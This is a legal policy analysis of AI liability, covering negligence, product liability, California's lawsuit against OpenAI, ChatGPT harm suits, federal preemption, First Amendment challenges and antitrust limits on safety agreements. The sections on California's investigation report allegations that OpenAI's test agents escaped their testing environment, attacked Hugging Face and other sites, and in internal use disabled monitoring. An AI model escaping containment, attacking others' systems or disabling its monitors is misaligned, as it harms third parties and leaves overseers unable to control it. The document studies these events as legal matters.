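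Negligence law also doesn't cover some losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover purely financial losses. A company that had to close for a week after an AI agent attacked its supplier might be unable to recover its losses for the same reason. The supplier could try suing under federal anti-hacking law, but that law requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts without instructions.

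### Is a model a product?

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. Courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product.

The most important AI ruling so far came in May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, a plaintiff can sue over missing age checks more easily than over something the chatbot said. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

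In the EU, a directive that applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 expressly treats software as a product. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

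Product liability also does not fit a model that the developer has never sold. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for the harm its AI caused however careful it had been. Courts reserve this rule for activities that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Negligence law is probably sufficient if adequate containment would have stopped OpenAI's agents, but the argument for strict liability is much stronger if nobody knows how to contain such agents reliably.

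### California's investigation of OpenAI

State attorneys general began investigating soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, more than a dozen asked OpenAI to preserve documents, Axios reports. Alabama's attorney general then announced a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

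California announced its formal investigation in September and on September 30 served an investigative subpoena, which lets the attorney general demand evidence before deciding whether to sue. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16.

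Suing gives the state stronger ways to get the missing information. It can now demand documents through the court and question OpenAI's staff under oath. If OpenAI ignored a court order to answer, the judge could fine it or treat disputed facts as proved.

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed "Does", which lets the state add other defendants later.

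### What the complaint alleges

The complaint compares what OpenAI told the public about its tests with what the state says happened.

| Alleged assurance | Alleged reality |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
| It tested models in secure environments that they could not break out of | It used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" |
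| It had robust monitoring | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |

California's Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively but removed their safeguards for experiments. It blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

The caption of the OpenAI complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so a plaintiff can rely on violations of other statutes. But Attorney General Bonta has named such statutes at the start of other complaints. The opening paragraph of *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al.*, which concerns computer code for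 3D-printed guns, names two Civil Code sections alongside the Unfair Competition Law. The OpenAI complaint instead opens by alleging "violations of California law", so SB 53 does not seem to be central to it.

The Unfair Competition Law suits the state's purpose better because it allows an injunction. It also covers misleading statements about any subject, while SB 53 covers only those about catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has a separate framework for SB 53 and could argue that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary. That argument would not answer a deception claim, because a company can mislead people about a voluntary practice.

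To prove deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. It does not have to find a customer who relied on them or lost money. OpenAI could reasonably answer that "robust" is too vague to be false. That defense would be weaker for a promise of constant oversight, which a court can check against staffing records and logs.

### Whether the tests are a public nuisance

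In *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, Mills (2026) writes that California's lawsuit may be the first time a US state has used public nuisance law over AI agents' behavior in internal tests. Typical public nuisances include blocked roads and polluted rivers.

Nuisance suits over products have had mixed results. California cities and counties sued makers of lead paint and settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. Bonta's claim has an advantage over both because it concerns OpenAI's own activities, and agents that leave a laboratory and attack other people's computers are a bit like chemicals leaking from a factory.

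The state also has to show that the danger continues and affects the public, not just Hugging Face. It points to similar attacks on other organizations and to OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said in August that it was moving tests into more isolated environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. If those changes worked, a judge might find little left to stop. But the state can answer with OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

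### OpenAI's reply and the orders California wants

According to Boone, OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that the state seemed to be singling the company out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The comparison with other laboratories might help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But a court can still find normal precautions inadequate, as Learned Hand did in 1932 when he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them either. The comparison also helps the state argue that the danger was foreseeable, because OpenAI should have prepared for a danger that every laboratory has identified. And it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests.

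The state wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also wants penalties, restitution of money OpenAI obtained improperly and the surrender of any profits from the violations. Mills reports that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. OpenAI may argue that this makes an injunction unnecessary, but it could end a voluntary program at any time, while an injunction would bind it until a court changed the order.

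An injunction needs precise terms to be useful. A judge could enforce an order to keep specified cyber tests off the internet, but an order to "test models safely" would lead to repeated disputes over what counts as safe. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing conduct counts as a separate violation. A year of daily violations would cost at most about $2.2 million, so the judge's power to hold the company in contempt matters more.

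### From $400,000 to $5 billion

The maximum penalty in California's suit is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| One violation is | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action the agents took in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each misled customer | 1 million | $5 billion |

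The second row uses the number of attacker actions that Headwaters Wire reports from the complaint. This method is the least convincing, since a single decision to run an unsafe test could lead to ten actions or ten thousand. All three rows apply only if both defendants are responsible for every violation. The foundation might argue that it did not run the tests or make all the statements.

Counting each customer as a violation fits the deception claim best, and California's courts have long counted violations by the number of people a business misled or the number of misleading messages it sent. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

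The state would still need evidence of how many people saw OpenAI's assurances. Millions use ChatGPT, but few have read the Preparedness Framework. If only 2,000 customers saw a misleading statement, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. 100,000 customers would have to see it for the maximum to reach $500 million, the gain from skipping a safety test in the earlier deterrence example. A judge can also set the penalty well below the maximum, and the constitutional limit on excessive fines makes a $5 billion penalty unlikely.

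### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Most other state lawsuits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida filed the first on June 1, 2026, against Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

The Florida Attorney General wants Altman held personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". SB 53 penalizes only the developer, but general law can also make a manager liable. Florida will probably have to show that Altman took part in the wrongdoing or directed it, because being chief executive is not usually enough.

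Florida's complaint discusses the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a student killed two people and wounded six. Court documents showed that he had exchanged more than 270 messages with ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A negligence claim over the shooting would have to show that those messages helped cause it, even though the shooter himself decided to kill. For its deceptive practices claim, Florida can try to prove that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe without proving why any particular person became violent.

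Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, which also reports more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

More cases could follow. In June, 42 attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James served OpenAI with a broad subpoena, according to Tom's Hardware. Its topics included minors, health data, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

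Kentucky has brought a similar case against Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state accuses the company of claiming its service was suitable for minors and failing to disclose that chatbots could assure children they were real. A court can assess both allegations without understanding how the model works.

Causation is harder to prove in the private suits, because families must usually show that a chatbot contributed to a particular death or injury. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company responded that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chat logs show it urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents' lawyers rely on the same logs to show that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's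 own act, but there are exceptions, which plaintiffs now want to extend to chatbots.

No court appears to have reached a final judgment on OpenAI's responsibility in either the state or private cases, but lawsuits can have effects before a judgment. In September 2025, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the steps OpenAI had taken after the parents sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

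### Suing before a catastrophe

Negligence and product liability claims normally require an injury. If a laboratory nearly releases a virus that could kill millions, nobody can collect damages for the deaths it risked causing.

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, are trying to use the Unfair Competition Law to prevent such harm. In November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking the court to freeze training and deployment, according to Mills. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that no reliable method exists to control frontier systems. It cites the developers' own statements as evidence, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

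Those statements help show foreseeability, but the nonprofits face other obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it had to divert resources to respond to the threat. California judges can also decline to decide complex policy questions that belong to the legislature, and freezing five companies' work would be an unusually large policy decision for a state judge. A narrower order against a specific dangerous test would have a better chance.

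### Lawsuits compared with regulation

California filed its complaint four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for litigation. A judge could order temporary changes before trial, but a final decision may take years, and OpenAI could train several generations of models in that time. A regulator can act faster if it has emergency powers, but may not without them. For example, the EU's AI Office was still assessing OpenAI's answers in early December.

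Lawsuits are better than SB 53's disclosure rules at getting evidence about a particular failure. The rules let developers summarize their own risk assessments, while a plaintiff's lawyer can request the emails in which engineers discussed the risks. But much of that evidence may stay confidential, because courts often protect trade secrets and a settlement can end a case before the public sees the documents.

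Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns, according to a summary in the legal blog The ALI Adviser, that developers may investigate and disclose fewer poorly understood risks if the results could be used against them. OpenAI's count of its losses of control is now one of the main allegations against it, and another company might decide to stop counting as a result. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company that stayed ignorant to avoid liability would be breaking another rule.

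General law covers many cases that frontier statutes miss, including small developers, models below the compute threshold and injuries to one person. Each state can also use its own law. But an order against OpenAI doesn't bind Anthropic or Google, whereas a regulator can write one rule for all of them. Lawyers at the other companies will study the order, but they may have to wait for another case to learn whether a different safeguard is good enough.

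### What insurance covers

Insurance could strengthen liability if insurers charged careless developers more or refused to cover them. Instead, some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business's policy may therefore not cover mistakes made by a chatbot it uses. Specialist insurers sell AI coverage, but mostly in amounts suited to ordinary business losses.

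The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. OpenAI could not use any of it to pay a penalty in Bonta's suit, because California forbids insurers from covering penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law.

No private insurance policy seems likely to cover the worst outcomes. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's amended prospectus, which warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. A developer also can't pay more than it has, so if a company with $100 billion in assets caused $1 trillion in damage, its victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses. The company would have too little reason to prevent the disaster, because nine-tenths of the cost would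 fall on other people.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Operators of large reactors must each buy $500 million of insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount. Frontier developers could have a similar pool without the liability cap, so a company that caused a larger disaster would still risk everything it owned.

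## Legal obstacles: preemption, constitutional challenges and antitrust

A developer that has broken a state law can escape a penalty by showing that federal law displaces that law or that the state law violates the Constitution. Developers that agree among themselves to be more careful may be breaking antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to do less.

### What a president can do to a state law

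Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law but does not include executive orders. President Trump therefore could not repeal SB 53 by signing an order, and a company sued under SB 53 could not cite one as a defense. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation, but only if Congress gave it power over the subject.

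His order of December 11, 2025 instead tells federal officials to put pressure on states until Congress passes a national standard. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives these instructions:

- **Attorney General:** set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Commerce secretary:** list the "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and deny those states some leftover federal broadband money.
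- **Other agencies:** consider giving grants only to states that have no such law or promise not to enforce it while the grant lasts.
- **Federal Communications Commission (FCC):** consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- **Federal Trade Commission:** explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
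- **White House advisers:** draft a preemption bill that spares state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI.

The FCC standard would threaten SB 53 most directly, since SB 53 is largely a disclosure law. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications, not over the safety of AI models. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's attempt to stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules, because no statute authorized it. A court could reject the FCC's AI standard for the same reason.

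The funding threats could work without a court ruling if a state decided it needed the money more than the law. But courts have repeatedly stopped administrations from adding grant conditions that Congress did not authorize.

The Justice Department has mostly left the frontier laws alone, and neither the task force nor the rest of the department appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. In August 2026 the department did back xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its opinion without suing the state. A federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the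 state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

In November the department created a second AI task force. Unlike the first, it coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The Great American AI Act

Congress can preempt state AI laws, which the president can't do. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds.

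The draft would not preempt laws that apply to everyone, common-law claims or rules on what happens after a model is deployed. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

The draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It would replace them with similar federal duties that state attorneys general could enforce. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* says violations could cost up to $1 million a day and attorneys general could seek injunctions. SB 53 offers no injunctions and has no clear daily penalty, so California's attorney general might have stronger powers under the federal law than under the state law it would replace.

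Employees would gain less. The draft would protect contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, but it would cover only people who report a violation of federal law. Bullock (2026) objects in *Congress Should Do Something* that legal AI development could also create serious dangers that the government ought to hear about.

#### How far the wording reaches

Charlie Bullock, of the research organization LawAI, thinks the draft would also displace many state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock overlooks the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of parameter values or weights, while the Texas law regulates systems, the finished products that companies build around models.

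Bullock's main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The court held that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, so federal law preempted it. By the same logic, a state could not avoid preemption under the draft by regulating the sale of a chatbot if the only way to comply was to retrain the model.

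The narrow reading fits the text better for most laws on AI products, because a company can usually comply by adding a filter, an age check or a warning. Bullock's reading is more convincing for the few duties that only a change in training could satisfy. The sponsors could settle much of the dispute by naming the laws they want to displace.

#### A framework and a shutdown order

Under both readings, the draft would almost certainly preempt a state duty to publish a safety framework. A framework explains how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which is almost exactly how the draft defines development. California could argue that it regulates only the publication, but SB 53 also makes companies follow what they publish. A state rule on monitoring customers' use of a released model should survive preemption.

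A state power to shut down models, like the one in AB 1, would survive only in part:

| What the state orders the developer to stop | Would the draft allow it? |
|---|---|
| Training a model | No |
| Releasing a model for the first time | Probably not, because the decision to release is part of development |
| Using an unreleased model inside the company | Only if internal use counts as deployment |
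| Offering a model that is already on the market | Yes |

The third row matters because internal use does not count as deployment under SB 53. If a court read the draft the same way, everything a company did with an unreleased model would count as happening before deployment. California could then order OpenAI to withdraw a chatbot, but not to switch off an internal research model like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

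The draft would also block future state laws, which worries Bullock more than losing existing ones. For example, SB 27's limits on computing power for research would have little chance of surviving.

The sponsors have since narrowed the preemption. In July they introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that this version preempted state rules only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and that the latest revision leaves stronger state laws in place. But the original wording could return in another bill.

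### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption usually argue first that complying with many different state laws is costly. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin warns of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

This argument is weaker than it sounds when applied to frontier safety. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and Bullock calls their transparency rules substantially identical. The heaviest duties also fall on companies that can easily afford lawyers. The cost would become a serious objection if twenty states each required different tests before a release.

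Bullock gives a better reason for federal law: the federal government has far more expertise and experience in writing technical rules. Under SB 53, xAI can comply with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks. Bullock also doubts that a New York financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as Commerce could.

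The states' best reply is that they have passed laws and Congress has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly because it offered almost nothing in return. State lawmakers still fear losing the power to limit AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that leaving states to regulate deployment gives them too little authority, because developers do the core safety work before deployment.

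Three years is also long enough for new dangers to emerge. If Congress passed a weak law in 2027 and a new danger appeared in 2028, states could not respond until 2030. A federal minimum that states may exceed avoids that problem, though it would create some duplication. If Congress insists on displacing state duties, it should displace only those that a federal duty replaces, and only once the federal duty is in force.

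In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) do not expect the Democrats' midterm victories to end the patchwork of state laws.

### Forcing a company to speak

Even without a federal statute to rely on, a developer can challenge a state law under the Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Since a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements, courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

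xAI is testing these limits in a suit against California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026. The law makes developers of generative AI publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes. xAI sued in December 2025, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief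 supporting California that argues companies should not be the gatekeepers of information about their own systems.

Judge Bernal's ruling was appealed (No. 26-1591), and in July CAIDP expected an opinion by the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). Anyone relying on the ruling should first check the status of the appeal.

The ruling gives SB 53 only modest support. It is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other judges need not follow it. It also concerned summaries of training data, which are mostly factual, whereas a safety framework contains the company's judgments about which catastrophes are plausible and how much protection is enough. A developer challenging SB 53 would cite a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a California law requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court blocked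 the law partly because it forced businesses to give opinions.

California could answer that the children's law made companies judge lawful speech, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a framework is more like a chemical plant's safety plan than an editorial. That distinction seems sound, but the outcome is uncertain enough that an attorney general might prefer to bring a first case over a missing incident report. That case would be safer because an incident report is a factual account that goes to the state in confidence.

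The same uncertainty affects federal bills. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down the transparency duties in the July FRONTIER Act, the bill's preemption of state law would remain. States would lose less than it first appears, because the First Amendment would also threaten similar state duties, but they could not try again with a more carefully worded law. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends the preemption if the federal duties are struck down.

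### Trade secrets and other states' companies

xAI also calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. If a law makes a company publish a secret, competitors can use it and the company loses most of its value.

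A company that claims the law takes its trade secrets must first show that the law requires it to reveal one. A high-level summary might say only that a developer used licensed news articles, without naming the publishers or the price. CAIDP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. Even a successful claim might lead only to compensation, since courts normally don't block a taking if the owner can sue for payment.

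This argument barely applies to SB 53, because the law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. It would be stronger against a law that required companies to publish their full safety tests or training methods.

The December 2025 order raises another objection, that state AI laws may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. A developer in Seattle could argue that California's rules in practice determine how it tests a model for the whole country.

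The commerce argument against SB 53 would probably fail. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, and several of the companies it burdens most are Californian. But no federal statute preempted the pork law, whereas California lost a 2012 case over another pig law because a federal statute did preempt it. A preemption bill in Congress is therefore a more serious threat to an attorney general enforcing SB 53 than the commerce argument.

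### When competitors agree to slow down

Antitrust law affects a different kind of accountability, in which companies hold each other to a shared promise. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to supply less is a classic violation because it usually raises prices. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to release new models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better models and the companies would have less reason to cut prices.

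A good motive is not enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 because defendants cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The claim that racing makes AI developers careless is similar and may fail for the same reason.

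Agreements about safety can also make products less safe. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement.

Courts are more lenient toward agreements that improve a product or set a fair standard, and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The risk therefore depends on what the companies agree to:

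| Agreement | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about cyberattacks | Low |
| Use the same tests for dangerous abilities | Fairly low, if smaller rivals can use them too |
| Release no model that fails a common test | Moderate, and higher if the companies can use the test to exclude rivals |
| Halve spending on training for a year | High |

Congress has already protected the first kind in a 2015 cybersecurity law, which the draft Great American AI Act would extend to 2035. The 2015 law does not cover an agreement on how fast to train models.

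#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The subscribers have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Four executives can reach the same opinion separately, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior alone does not make a conspiracy. Companies may also jointly ask the government to regulate them, even if the regulation would reduce competition. The case looks weak unless the subscribers find private messages in which the companies coordinated their plans.

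It could still make companies cautious, because a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times its loss. Suppose an illegal slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million people for a year:

10 million × $2 × 12 × 3 = $720 million

A company acting alone does not violate Section 1, so Anthropic's pause in November carries much less risk if it was as "unilateral" as Dario Amodei says. An offer to pause if competitors do the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat an invitation to collude as a violation even if nobody accepts.

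#### A waiver or guidance

The Associated Press reports that Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about most safety work, since companies can compare test methods or warn each other about stolen passwords without discussing release dates. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about the pace of AI development.

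In a waiver, the Justice Department can promise not to sue, but only a statute can stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense in antitrust cases if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved as necessary for the national defense. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies and could try it for AI security, though a general slowdown in AI development would be harder to fit within the statute.

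Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption might protect companies that used safety meetings to discuss prices or keep out a new competitor. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object. Its answer would not bind private plaintiffs, but a company that had described its plan honestly would be in a much better position in court.

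Guidance should be enough for shared tests and warnings. For a joint slowdown, a legal limit is safer than a private agreement, because companies that separately obey the same law are not conspiring. A limit like the one in SB 27 would slow all the large developers without requiring them to negotiate with each other.
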